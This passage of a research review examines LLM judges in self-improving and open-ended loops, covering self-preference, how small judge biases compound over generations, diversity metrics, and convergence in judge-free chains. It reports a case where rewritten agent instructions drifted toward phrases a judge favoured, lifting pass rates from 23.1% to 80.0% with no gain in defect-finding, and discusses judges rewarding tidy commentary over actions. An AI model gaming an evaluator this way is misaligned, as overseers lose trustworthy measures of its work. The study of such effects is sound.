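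Zhao and colleagues measured how much the critique contributed by removing it and passing on only the numerical score. On a set of chart-drawing tasks, the result fell from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100. A single attempt without evolution scored 46.20, so the critique accounted for roughly 40% of the improvement, assuming the same model wrote the charts in all three cases. However, the system's judge also gave the final scores, so some of the gain could come from following its advice rather than from drawing better charts.

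The same problem affects the tests of reasoning and planning, where the judge that did the steering also gave the scores, which rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On software projects, three rounds raised the share of requirements met from 48.5% to 61.9%. The share of projects completed in full fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, but this appears to be a difference of one project, too small to mean much by itself.

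Zhao and colleagues also checked the judge's consistency by having it score the same charts repeatedly at a setting that makes its output more random. The scores agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.895 out of a possible 1. This agreement rules out much random error but not bias, because a judge that always rewards gridlines would be just as consistent. The paper reports no measure of variety, so it doesn't show whether the four candidates became more alike.

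A loop can also adapt to the wording a judge favours without written advice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one model rewrites the instructions of an agent that reviews contracts and similar documents, while a judge scores the results. The rewritten instructions drifted towards phrases that the judge favoured, and the pass rate for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

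This drift does not require self-preference. The judge favoured certain phrases from the start, and the search found an easy way to supply them. If a judge already favours its own model's habits, the search would need to change the outputs less to score well when that model is also the generator.

### Does a judge's idea of interesting match people's?

A judge's preference does little harm in a loop if people share it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a judge's ratings with mathematicians' choices, using Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Mathlib's contributors list the main results of each file in the documentation, which gives 3,205 theorems. Gangloff also used named theorems and theorems from curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100.

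The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, read each statement without its name and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider it. A second method fitted weights to features a program can calculate, including the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the range of subfields the proof draws on. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a theorem people singled out above one from the same subfield that they did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

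| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Calculated features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge's assessments of interest clearly overlap with people's, but a handful of measurements predicted people's choices at least as well. The comparison favours the measurements because they include information about the proof, which the judge did not see, and because Gangloff fitted their weights to the kind of choices they had to predict, then tested them on held-out files. The judge had no such training. When given the proof, the judge roughly matched the measurements on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on curated lists.

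Gangloff attributes the judge's lead over the features to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. The features can't capture whether a result is in the canon, because that isn't a property of its statement or proof. This knowledge helps predict which existing theorems people value, but it should help less with a result that a loop has just produced, which isn't in any textbook yet. A judge might then favour results that resemble the canon, although this study did not test that.

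The theorems also all came from people, so the judge had no text of its own to favour. If a Qwen model both proposed and rated conjectures, its ratings would reflect both its ability to recognise interesting conjectures and any bias towards its own model's output, and these figures could not separate the two.

Wahi rewrote a judge's instructions over six rounds to try to bring its scores closer to people's. The judge scored 54 directories of code from 1 to 5, and at the start its scores matched the reference scores exactly in 46.3% of cases. Wahi spent four rounds adding stricter definitions, score caps and checking steps, but exact agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the only change to the instructions was that the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose to 51.9%.

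Wahi concludes that the order of the output matters more than the wording of the criteria. The evidence is thin, since the percentages correspond to 25 matches in the first round, between 23 and 25 in the next four, and 28 in the last. Engineers had scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their scores had supplied the rest, so for most of the set the six rounds measured agreement with another model.

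### Judging what an agent did

In OMNI, OMNI-EPIC, QDAIF, MADE and QD-Rec, the judge assesses a task description, a text, a picture or a recommendation. None of these is a trajectory, which contains both an agent's actions and the agent's account of them. A judge assessing a trajectory may respond more to the account than to the actions.

OMNI-EPIC largely avoids this difficulty. Its judge decides whether a task is interesting before the robot moves, and a program then checks the outcome, for instance whether the robot has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues considered using a model to check the outcome from images of the robot, but such models were not accurate enough in early tests. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with the programs about the robot's success only 72.7% of the time.

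A loop without a task has no outcome to check, so the judge has to assess the trajectory or a summary of it.

In Wahi's contract-review system, the explanations scored better without any gain in accuracy. An agent's commentary on its own run resembles those explanations, so a judge that scores the whole trajectory could give the same behaviour a higher score if the commentary is better.

Two runs in the sandbox loop could trace the regular click to the failing sensor with identical commands, but one might have short, odd notes and the other a tidy paragraph after each step. A judge that prefers the tidy version would archive it, and the next run would start from a trajectory containing both the discovery and the paragraphs. The generator might copy both. Over several turns, the loop could settle on a style of reporting even if the judge had no preference about the behaviour.

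Summaries give the judge less to read, and if one model summarises every run, differences in the agents' prose matter less. But the summariser also determines which steps are included, and it may leave out the strange ones, such as the decision to listen to weather data.

An experiment could separate a judge's preference for commentary from its preference for actions by changing only the commentary. For example, a Qwen model could rewrite the commentary in runs by a Gemma agent, leaving every action and result unchanged. If these runs won 50% of comparisons with a fixed set of opponents when a Qwen judge read the original commentary, and 58% when it read Qwen's version, the rewriting would have added 8 percentage points.

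Some of that gain may come from clearer writing. If a judge unrelated to either model also raises its support, from 50% to 55%, then 5 of the 8 points reflect qualities that both judges reward, and the other 3 are specific to the Qwen judge. Awuni and colleagues used the same kind of comparison between judges for family preference.

The experimenter would also need the reverse test, in which one model writes all the commentary and different agents supply the actions. Matching the runs for quality would be harder in this test, because two agents without a task seldom do comparable things. If a Qwen judge still favoured the Qwen agent's runs more than other judges did, it would be responding to the agent's actions, and rewriting the commentary would not remove that preference.

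## How a small preference accumulates over generations

A judge's preference of a few percentage points can grow over generations of a loop or level off, depending on how the loop selects and copies. A simple invented model illustrates this, using figures that are calculated rather than measured.

### Two styles and a slightly biased judge

Suppose that every run in the sandbox loop comes in one of two equally good styles. The judge-like style has a tidy paragraph of commentary after each step, and the other has short, odd notes. Let p be the share of candidates in the judge-like style. To fill each place in the next generation, the loop draws two candidates at random, asks the judge which is better and copies the winner. There are three possible kinds of pair:

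- Both candidates are judge-like, with probability p², so the winner is too.
- Neither is judge-like, with probability (1 − p)², so the winner isn't either.
- The pair is mixed, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge-like candidate wins with probability 0.5 + d.

The share in the next generation is therefore

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(0.5 + d) = p + 2d p(1 − p).

A reasonable value for d is 0.05. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges gave answers from their own family an average support of 0.55, which corresponds to the lift of 0.067. With that value, the judge-like share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one generation, 73% after ten and 90% after 22. Starting from 10%, the share takes 44 generations to reach 90%. Growth is slow when either style is rare because the bias affects only mixed pairs, which make up 18% of all pairs when the judge-like share is 10% and half when it is 50%.

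The number of generations needed is roughly inversely proportional to d. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 110 generations if d is 0.01 and about 11 if d is 0.10.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a more general version of this process. In their setting, a model generates K outputs, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Some image generators work much like this, offering four pictures for each request. The user's choice depends on a fixed reward r(x), and the probability of output x in the next generation is

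p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × E[K e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + Σ e^{r(x_i)})],

where the sum runs over the K − 1 competing outputs and E averages over which ones they happen to be. With two styles and K = 2, this reduces to the recursion above. If K is very large, each generation multiplies the odds of the judge-like style by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the share goes from 50% to 90% in 11 generations instead of 22.

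Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, only the outputs with the highest reward eventually remain, assuming the new model perfectly reproduces the selected outputs. Under these conditions, even a tiny preference eventually eliminates the other outputs, and its size affects only how long this takes. Differences that don't affect the reward survive in their original proportions. For example, if the judge's score doesn't depend on whether a run uses weather logs or audio files, selection doesn't change the proportion of each.

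Researchers in evolutionary computing measure the strength of selection by takeover time, the time the best solution takes to fill a population under selection alone. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) reports that takeover slows as the worse candidate becomes more likely to win a comparison. In the two-style model, the disfavoured style wins 45% of mixed pairs, so selection is weak.

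### Other selection rules

Many loops score every candidate and keep only the best. Suppose scores within each style are normally distributed with the same spread. If a random judge-like candidate beats a random one in the other style 55% of the time, the judge-like style's average score is about 0.18 standard deviations higher.

That gap matters more at the top of the range than in the middle. If only the top tenth survives and the styles start equally common, about 11.5% of the judge-like candidates survive, compared with 8.5% of the others. The judge-like share rises from 50% to 58% in one generation and reaches 90% in about seven. This assumes that the generator restores the spread of scores each generation. If the survivors' copies all scored nearly alike, the judge would have little to select on.

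Fresh candidates limit the growth. Suppose that after each round of paired comparisons the loop replaces a tenth of the population with new runs, half of them judge-like. Then

p′ = 0.9 × [p + 0.1p(1 − p)] + 0.1 × 0.5.

The share stops changing when p′ = p, which gives 9p² + p − 5 = 0 and a share of about 69%. It settles at 95% if the loop replaces 1% of each generation, and at 52% if it replaces half.

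Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in data from a fixed reference source keeps the model within a bounded distance of that source. For K = 2, the guarantee holds only if selected outputs make up less than half of the training data, so it doesn't cover a loop that replaces only a tenth of its candidates with reference data. In the two-style model, however, even a tenth prevents a complete takeover.

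The preference builds up little or not at all if new candidates are generated independently of earlier winners. If a single archive cell receives 100 independent challengers, half of them judge-like, and keeps the text with the highest score, it ends up holding a judge-like text about 61% of the time. With 10,000 challengers, the figure rises only to about two-thirds. If the judge instead makes a new comparison between the current text and each challenger, as in QD-Rec for recommendations that are not novel, the figure is 55%, the same as in a single mixed pair.

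| Selection rule | Generations from 50% to 90% | Long-run judge-like share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the winner of each random pair | 22 | 100% |
| Copy one choice from very many candidates | 11 | 100% |
| Keep the top tenth by score | 7 | 100% |
| Copy winners of pairs, then replace a tenth | Never reached | 69% |
| One cell, 100 independent challengers, keep the best score | Never reached | 61% |
| One cell, independent challengers, repeated duels | Never reached | 55% |

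The long-run figures for the first four rules assume a very large population. The long-run figures for a single cell are the probability that a judge-like text occupies that cell.

### A shared style across different categories

Real archives fall between these cases because new texts usually derive from archived ones and may, as in QDAIF, land in a different cell from their parents.

Suppose an archive has 1,000 categories with one text in each. On every turn, the loop picks a text at random, and the generator writes a variant that keeps its style but falls into a random category. The judge compares the variant with the text already there. Let p now be the share of categories with a judge-like text. The number of these categories rises by one with probability 0.55p(1 − p) and falls by one with probability 0.45p(1 − p), so the average gain per turn is 0.1p(1 − p) categories. Over 1,000 turns,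 the share grows by about 0.1p(1 − p), as in one generation of the two-style model.

After about 22,000 turns, the judge-like style has spread from 50% of the cells to 90%. All 1,000 cells still contain a text, so a measure that counts filled cells would show no loss of variety, even though horror, romance and every other genre have converged on the same way of telling a story.

The spread would be slower in an archive that stores scores, as QDAIF's does, because each replacement raises the score that the next text must beat. If the new texts are all equally good, a cell's text is replaced only about four times in the first 100 attempts. The descendants of a judge-like text in one cell would then have fewer chances to enter other cells.

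A judge can also reduce variety in a quality that is not among its criteria. Ferbach and colleagues showed this with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and ships. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures, selected 2,500 using a reward, and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class for each picture. This reward did not single out any class, but the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the team mixed real pictures into the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced.

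A judge of trajectories could have a similar effect. If it rewards clear reports, and some kinds of exploration are hard to report clearly, those kinds would become rarer even though the judge does not penalise them directly.

### Variety lost by chance

A loop can lose variety even if its judge is fair. Suppose the population has N places and d is zero. Each place in the next generation is judge-like with probability p, independently of the others. The new share of judge-like places then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, derives the same variance for a body of text that a simple language model repeatedly replaces with its own output. Population geneticists call this random change drift.

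One measure of variety is the probability that two random draws differ in style, 2p(1 − p). Its average in the next generation follows from the variance:

E[2p′(1 − p′)] = 2[p − p² − p(1 − p)/N] = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N).

On average, chance removes 1/N of the remaining variety in each generation in a population of N. After 22 generations, 98% is left in a population of 1,000, 80% in a population of 100, and 32% in a population of 20. The biased judge leaves 34% over the same period in a very large population, so a similar loss in a small archive is weak evidence that the judge is biased.

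Rare styles are the most likely to disappear. If only one run in 100 resembles the one with the clicking sensor, the chance that the next generation contains none like it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, under a fair judge. With d = 0.05 against it, the chance rises to 40%, so most of the immediate risk to a single unusual run comes from its rarity.

Over many generations, chance and bias differ in direction. Chance favours each style equally often, while the judge pushes the same way every time. In a smaller version of the archive with duels, with 20 cells and half of them judge-like at the start, the probability that the judge-like style ends up in every cell is

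1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)^(N/2)),

which is 88% for N = 20. The other style takes over in the remaining 12% of runs, in spite of the judge. For 8 cells the figure is 69%, and for 100 it is above 99.9%. Starting from only 2 cells out of 20, the judge-like style takes over in 34% of runs, compared with 10% under a fair judge.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) found a similar effect of population size in real language models. GPT-4o agents had to agree on a label, either "Dog" or "Cat", and each learned only from the labels that others sent it, with no judge or reward. With 8 agents, the winning label varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently, which suggests that the agents shared a bias too weak to show in the smaller group. Tanaka's approximate formula for the probability that a label wins has the same form as the one above and depends on the bias multiplied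 by the population size.

A large archive is less likely to lose variety by chance, but a small bias is more likely to prevail in it. A developer who sees an archive of 20 settle on one style in a single run cannot tell whether chance or bias caused it.

### If one style is better

The two-style model assumes that the styles are equally good, which is the case where a small bias has the most influence. Suppose instead that the odd notes are better, and a fair judge would prefer them in 55% of mixed pairs. A judge with the same bias as before would choose each style half the time, and neither would gain. If a fair judge would prefer the odd notes 60% of the time, the biased judge would prefer them about 55% of the time. They would still spread, but going from 50% to 90% would take about 22 generations, compared with about 11 under a fair judge.

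When candidates vary in quality, a biased judge can also help at first by removing bad ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression, where a verifier filters synthetic data before each round of retraining. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. With a mildly biased one, the model can improve for a while because filtering removes random error. It eventually levels off or gets worse as it converges to the answer the verifier favours. Linear regression is far simpler than an agent loop, but the result is a reason not to treat early gains as proof that a judge's bias is harmless.

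Random error in the scores can also affect which versions a loop keeps. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving arithmetic problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items with known answers. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the set-up. The loop often kept versions that had scored well by chance. With 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on items the loop had not used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

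An archive cell that stores a single score has the same weakness, since a mediocre text with a lucky score can keep out better ones. Hu and Tang think this lock-in is possible in their loops, but they did not isolate it as a cause. Scoring each text several times would average out the luck but would not remove a judge's preference for a style.

### If the judge's preference changes

A fixed judge with fixed instructions should have a roughly constant preference. But if developers update the judge during a long run, or show it examples from the archive, its standards could move towards what the loop already produces.

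*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of feedback with human users. Users pick outputs, the generator trains on the picks, and the users' tastes shift a little towards the average output. Without outside data, the system can settle on any single output. An output with a large enough early lead takes over, though this is proved only for cases where that output already dominates and tastes already lean towards it. If the loop mixes in enough reference data each round, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts.

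If a judge's preferences shifted in this way, the winning style might not be the one it originally preferred. Odd notes could win if they became common early on by chance, because the judge would come to prefer them.

A judge instructed to reward novelty might instead favour a style less as it spreads. Suppose that d starts at 0.05 when the judge-like share is 50% and falls by 0.02 for every further ten percentage points. It reaches zero at a share of 75%, and the mixture stays there. Riis reached a comparable conclusion for text. When the simple language models in that analysis published whatever they generated, the shared text lost any structure that they could not reproduce from a few preceding words. Richer structure could persist when publication rewarded quality, correctness or novelty. But the judge has to require something that ordinary generation would not supply, and a judge that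 mistakes a familiar idea in new words for a new idea would not do so.

The tilt could also depend on rarity if judges are bad at recognising good candidates that are uncommon. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to show this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 16 attempts at each of more than 15,000 questions with known answers, and up to 128 at those it kept getting wrong. The same model then ranked sets of eight explanations without seeing the answers they led to. For the questions with the lowest share of correct attempts, it ranked an explanation with a correct answer above one with a wrong answer less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This rate rose steeply as correct attempts became more common, and the fitted curve was halfway to its maximum when they made up 14.7% of attempts.

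The judge was probably reacting to the difficulty of the question rather than to rarity itself. Ji and colleagues repeated the test with sets that always contained two correct explanations and six wrong ones, and found nearly the same curve, with its halfway point at 12.2%. The judge could not tell from these sets how rare the correct answer had been among all the attempts. Questions that the model seldom answers correctly are hard for it, and it also struggles to tell good explanations from bad ones on those questions. Some results below 50% could also come from errors in the answer keys, which would mark a common correct answer as wrong.

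This limits what the experiment implies about novelty. The run with the clicking sensor is rare because the agent seldom thinks of listening to weather data, but its result, a faulty sensor, is easy to understand, so a judge might assess it well. The finding applies more directly to discoveries that are rare because they are difficult, where a judge no stronger than the generator could prefer a plausible mistake.

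The pattern also depended on the generator. When the same judge ranked explanations from Mimo v2.5 with reasoning turned off, the judge's accuracy hardly varied with the share of correct attempts. Even on questions where less than an eighth of the attempts were correct, the judge's first choice was correct 6 percentage points more often than a majority vote, which rarely picks an uncommon answer. All of these tests concern a single final choice, so they don't show what would happen if later candidates built on the judge's picks.

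### If the generator does not copy the style

The model also assumes that a descendant keeps its parent's style. A real generator rewrites what it receives and may revert to its own default style. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares repeated self-training to the way languages change as each generation learns from the last, with the trained model's built-in tendencies influencing every round.

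Suppose one descendant in ten ignores its parent's style and takes the generator's default. If that default is judge-like half the time, the equation is the same as for fresh candidates, and the judge-like share again settles at 69%. Imperfect copying therefore preserves variety when the generator's defaults are varied.

Suppose the generator's default output is judge-like 90% of the time, which is plausible when the judge and the generator are the same model. The judge-like share of the archive then settles at about 95%, compared with 90% under a fair judge. That is 45 percentage points above an even mixture, of which the generator's default accounts for 40 and the judge's preference for only 5.

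## Separating the judge's narrowing from the generator's

An archive that is 95% judge-like looks the same whether the judge's preference or the generator's defaults caused this. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter needs a measure of variety that does not depend on the judge. The experimenter also needs a comparison loop with no judge, because such loops often narrow sharply on their own.

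### Measuring variety

Category coverage, which Faldor and colleagues used for OMNI-EPIC's tasks, is the number of filled categories. If an experimenter sorts the sandbox runs into ten categories by the files and programs they use, and one run falls in each, coverage is 10 out of 10 even if all ten runs do the same thing, such as open a file, count its lines and print a table.

Mean embedding distance needs no categories, but it can stay the same when the number of distinct texts falls. It is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of texts, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. If ten reports are all 0.5 apart, the mean is 0.5. If five of the ten are instead copies of one report and five are copies of another, and these two reports are 0.9 apart, then 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 0.9 and 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is still 0.5.

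A covering radius would detect that collapse. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) pick 100 widely spaced items from an archive and calculate the smallest radius at which spheres around those items contain the whole archive. For two clusters of identical reports, the radius is zero. However, an archive full of random noise can have a large radius, so a large radius doesn't always indicate meaningful variety.

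Embedding distances also depend on format. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, asked 102 people and models from seven developers for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a hammer. The average distance was 0.738 between two people's lists and 0.459 between two models' lists. For one-word answers alone, the distances were 0.850 and 0.708. The models were still more alike than the people, but the gap shrank by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. Some of the original gap probably came from the way models phrase their answers, though dropping the longer answers also removes some of the ideas.

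In human sorting, people put candidates that express the same idea into one pile. Sorters can miss a similarity that appears in only a small share of the runs. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 runs in an archive end with the same trick, and each sorter reads 20 runs. A typical sorter sees the trick once and has no reason to think it is repeated. Sorters who group runs by topic may also miss a habit that all the topics share.

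The experimenter should not measure the diversity of runs with the same judge that selected them. Suppose a judge admits a run to the archive only if it classifies the run as new, and 50 runs have entered. If the experimenter then uses the same judge to count the distinct runs, the count will be close to 50, because every run has already passed that test. People sorting the same runs might find 12 kinds. A judge that classifies new wording as a new idea will do so both when it selects runs and when it counts them, so its count cannot reveal the error.

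A second model used in the measurement can bring the problem back. For one of their measures, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a one-sentence caption for each image and then embedded the captions. Such a measure will understate the differences between images if the captioning model uses stock descriptions, and overstate them if it describes small differences at length.

### How much people repeat one another

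A group of people given the same task will also produce some duplicates. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, use this ordinary repetition as the baseline. Let K(x, y) be the similarity of two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, κ_H its average over pairs of human outputs, and κ_A its average over pairs from one model. The human-relative diversity ratio is

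ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H).

The model repeats itself as much as people repeat one another when ρ = 1, and more when ρ < 1. The excess crowding is Δ = κ_A − κ_H.

The human outputs were 87 very short stories from a Reddit forum, 3,047 unusual uses for five objects, and 659 slogans that the team collected from 95 people for a new smartphone. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced 50 outputs for every story prompt, object and product. The values for all nine combinations of model and task were below 1, as were the upper bounds of their 95% confidence intervals.

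GPT-5.4's slogans had the lowest published ratio, with ρ = 0.179 and Δ = 0.331. These values imply an average similarity of about 0.60 between two human slogans and about 0.93 between two of the model's.

The size of the deficit depends heavily on what K measures. For GPT-5.4's slogans, the ratio was 0.368 when K was the share of words in common. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's unusual uses, it rose from 0.309 with embeddings to 0.715 when K measured only whether two answers expressed the same underlying use.

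The second of these figures may understate the narrowing. When K is either 0 or 1, κ is the probability that two outputs match, and ρ barely changes while matches are rare. If two people gave the same use 3% of the time and two outputs of a model did so 10% of the time, ρ would be 0.90/0.97, or 0.93, even though repetition had more than tripled. Experimenters should therefore report κ_A and κ_H as well as ρ.

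All of these outputs were independent answers to a prompt, with no loop or judge, so the generators were narrow before any selection. The equivalent baseline for the sandbox loop would be a group of people left alone with the same weather logs, audio program and broken printer.

### Loops with no judge

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) examines what happens when a generator works on its own output. Language models altered a small program that steered an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row. The chain kept every valid alteration, whether or not it was an improvement, and each new program became the starting point for the next.

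The team tracked the exact program and its structure separately. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` has the structure `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`. Replacing `TURN_LEFT` with `TURN_RIGHT` changes the program but not its structure.

In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, it visited fewer than 20 structures, so over 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a structure it had already used. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, and visited about 143 structures each.

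The team then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each. The table gives the average number of different programs and structures per chain.

| Mutation method | Programs | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model, asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model, asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
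| Classical mutation | about 270 | 143 |

Step size may explain part of the contrast. A model told to make a small change may swap one direction for another, which can never produce a new structure, while the classical operator often replaces a whole branch. But small steps alone don't explain why the model kept returning to exactly the same programs. In one chain, it alternated between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

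The models also differed in how much they explored. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs (counting the first) and 225 structures. Reasoning versions explored more than the ordinary versions of the same models. However, each of the seven models ran only one chain per instruction, and all are older or smaller than current frontier models. The measure also ignores what the programs do, so two programs with the same structure could behave differently.

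Image generation can also narrow. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 chains with varied starting prompts had ended in 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. The result held for other pairs of models and at all seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

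No judge rejected anything in these loops. An unusual detail disappears if the description omits it, and the image generator then replaces it with something common.

Chains can each settle in a different place, so a chain that settles has not necessarily converged with the others. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) compared each image in a similar loop with the one before it, and the similarity was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards. This shows that each chain soon stops changing much. The 12 motifs are stronger evidence of lost variety because they come from a comparison across chains.

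Texts in retelling chains similarly drift towards particular properties. Perez and colleagues (2024) passed texts from one language model to the next, as in a game of telephone. Gurkan and colleagues report that the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of the texts moved towards equilibrium values over successive rewrites. Perez and colleagues estimated these values, or attractors, by regressing each property's final value on its initial value.

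An invented example shows how such a regression locates an attractor. Suppose that positivity runs from 0 to 1 and that

final positivity = 0.42 + 0.4 × initial positivity.

A gloomy text that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.46, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.78. A text that starts at 0.7 stays there, so 0.7 is the attractor. The slope of 0.4 means that 40% of the original distance from the attractor remains at the end of the chain. A slope near 1 would mean almost no pull toward the attractor, and a slope of 0 would mean the starting text makes no difference.

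A judge that favours texts with a positivity near 0.7 would appear to have caused this narrowing if nobody ran the chain without it.

### Similarity between models

Using generators from several developers may add less variety than expected, because different models often give similar answers. The 0.459 in Wenger and Kenett's experiment was already an average over models from seven developers. In a separate comparison with ten objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five Llama models. The difference was not statistically significant, so changing the developer added hardly more variety than changing the Llama version.

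Instructions to be original slightly increased the variation between models. Wenger and Kenett told the models that they were about to take a creativity test and would receive $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones seem, if anything, closer together. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the releases into nine periods and compared only models from different providers within each period. The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

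To check that the trend did not depend on the providers with the most models, the team repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider and period. The slope was negative every time. This makes the direction fairly secure for these prompts and this embedding model, but it does not show that the models' ideas have converged. The team embedded each list of uses as a single text and did not control for length or layout. If newer models write longer lists in a more standard format, their lists would look more alike even if the range of ideas had not changed. Each model also answered each prompt only once.

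The similarity between models complicates the choice of judge as well as the choice of generator. If the generator is a Qwen model, a Gemma judge could favour runs close to the defaults the two models share, and an experimenter who checked only for family preference would miss this.

### Loops that keep their variety

The instruction in the loop can matter as much as the model. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had one model repeatedly transform its own previous output. The texts settled into a stable cluster when the instruction was to paraphrase, but not when it was to negate.

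Tacheny counts a stretch of a chain as a cluster if each text is similar enough to the one before it and no text is too far from the group's centre, apart from brief lapses. The dispersion, which is the distance from the centre to the furthest text, shrank over time in the paraphrasing loop. A chain counts as exploratory if it neither forms a lasting cluster nor cycles between several. The label depends on the chosen thresholds and describes only a finite run, so an exploratory chain might still settle later. It also doesn't measure quality, since a loop can be exploratory by producing one pointless contradiction after another.

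Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that bland, uniform output is not mathematically inevitable and reflects choices about prompts and sampling. The results for single answers mostly support this. In Azad and Baten's study, all nine combinations had a higher ratio at the highest temperature tested than at the lowest. Giving GPT-5.4 a mixture of personalities raised the ratio for its slogans from 0.179 to about 0.93.

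A loop seems harder to fix with sampling alone, because Hintze and colleagues' image chains converged at every temperature. A higher temperature makes each output less predictable, but the same model then processes that output and may pull it back towards the usual motifs. Changing the instruction alters the step itself, which may be why a request for exploratory modifications kept Gurkan and colleagues' chains about as varied as classical mutation did.

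Selection can also slow narrowing. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B learned from machine-written text for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on either all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that LLaMA-2-13B scored highest. The scores reflected whether a passage could support answers to factual questions, was free of contradictions and kept its meaning in a summary.

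The share of irregular English verb forms in LLaMA-2's text fell by 42.7% over the ten generations without a filter, as rarer forms such as "wrung" gave way to "wringed". It fell by only 15.3% with the quality filter. The team also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings shared a structure. This score began at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Since the random filter discarded just as much text, the benefit must have come from what the evaluator chose.

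The paper's third piece of evidence, the Zipf exponent, is harder to interpret and less direct than the verb forms. The exponent describes how steeply word frequency falls from common words to rare ones. It dropped from 1.07 to 0.82 without a filter and to 0.97 with the quality filter. The paper treats a lower exponent as narrowing, but it means that word frequencies are more even, which on its own would suggest a wider vocabulary.

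The evaluator came from the same family as one of the two generators, yet the structure score held up about equally well for both (0.48 for LLaMA-2 and 0.47 for Mistral). A check with Flan-T5-XL, from a third family, also supported the benefit of quality filtering. But the team did not measure whether the retained text moved closer to the evaluator's style, which could happen even if irregular verbs remained.

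The filter's criteria probably explain much of its success. A reader can't answer questions from a passage that has lost its content, so the evaluator had a reason to reject such passages. A judge that picks the more interesting of two explorations has no such test.

### Selection compared with chance

An experimenter can isolate a judge's effect by pairing it with a generator that has none of a language model's habits. Earle and colleagues did this by recreating Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, each produced by a small neural network. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and an ordinary program randomly changed the networks behind them. The new version keeps that program but has vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, choose the pictures.

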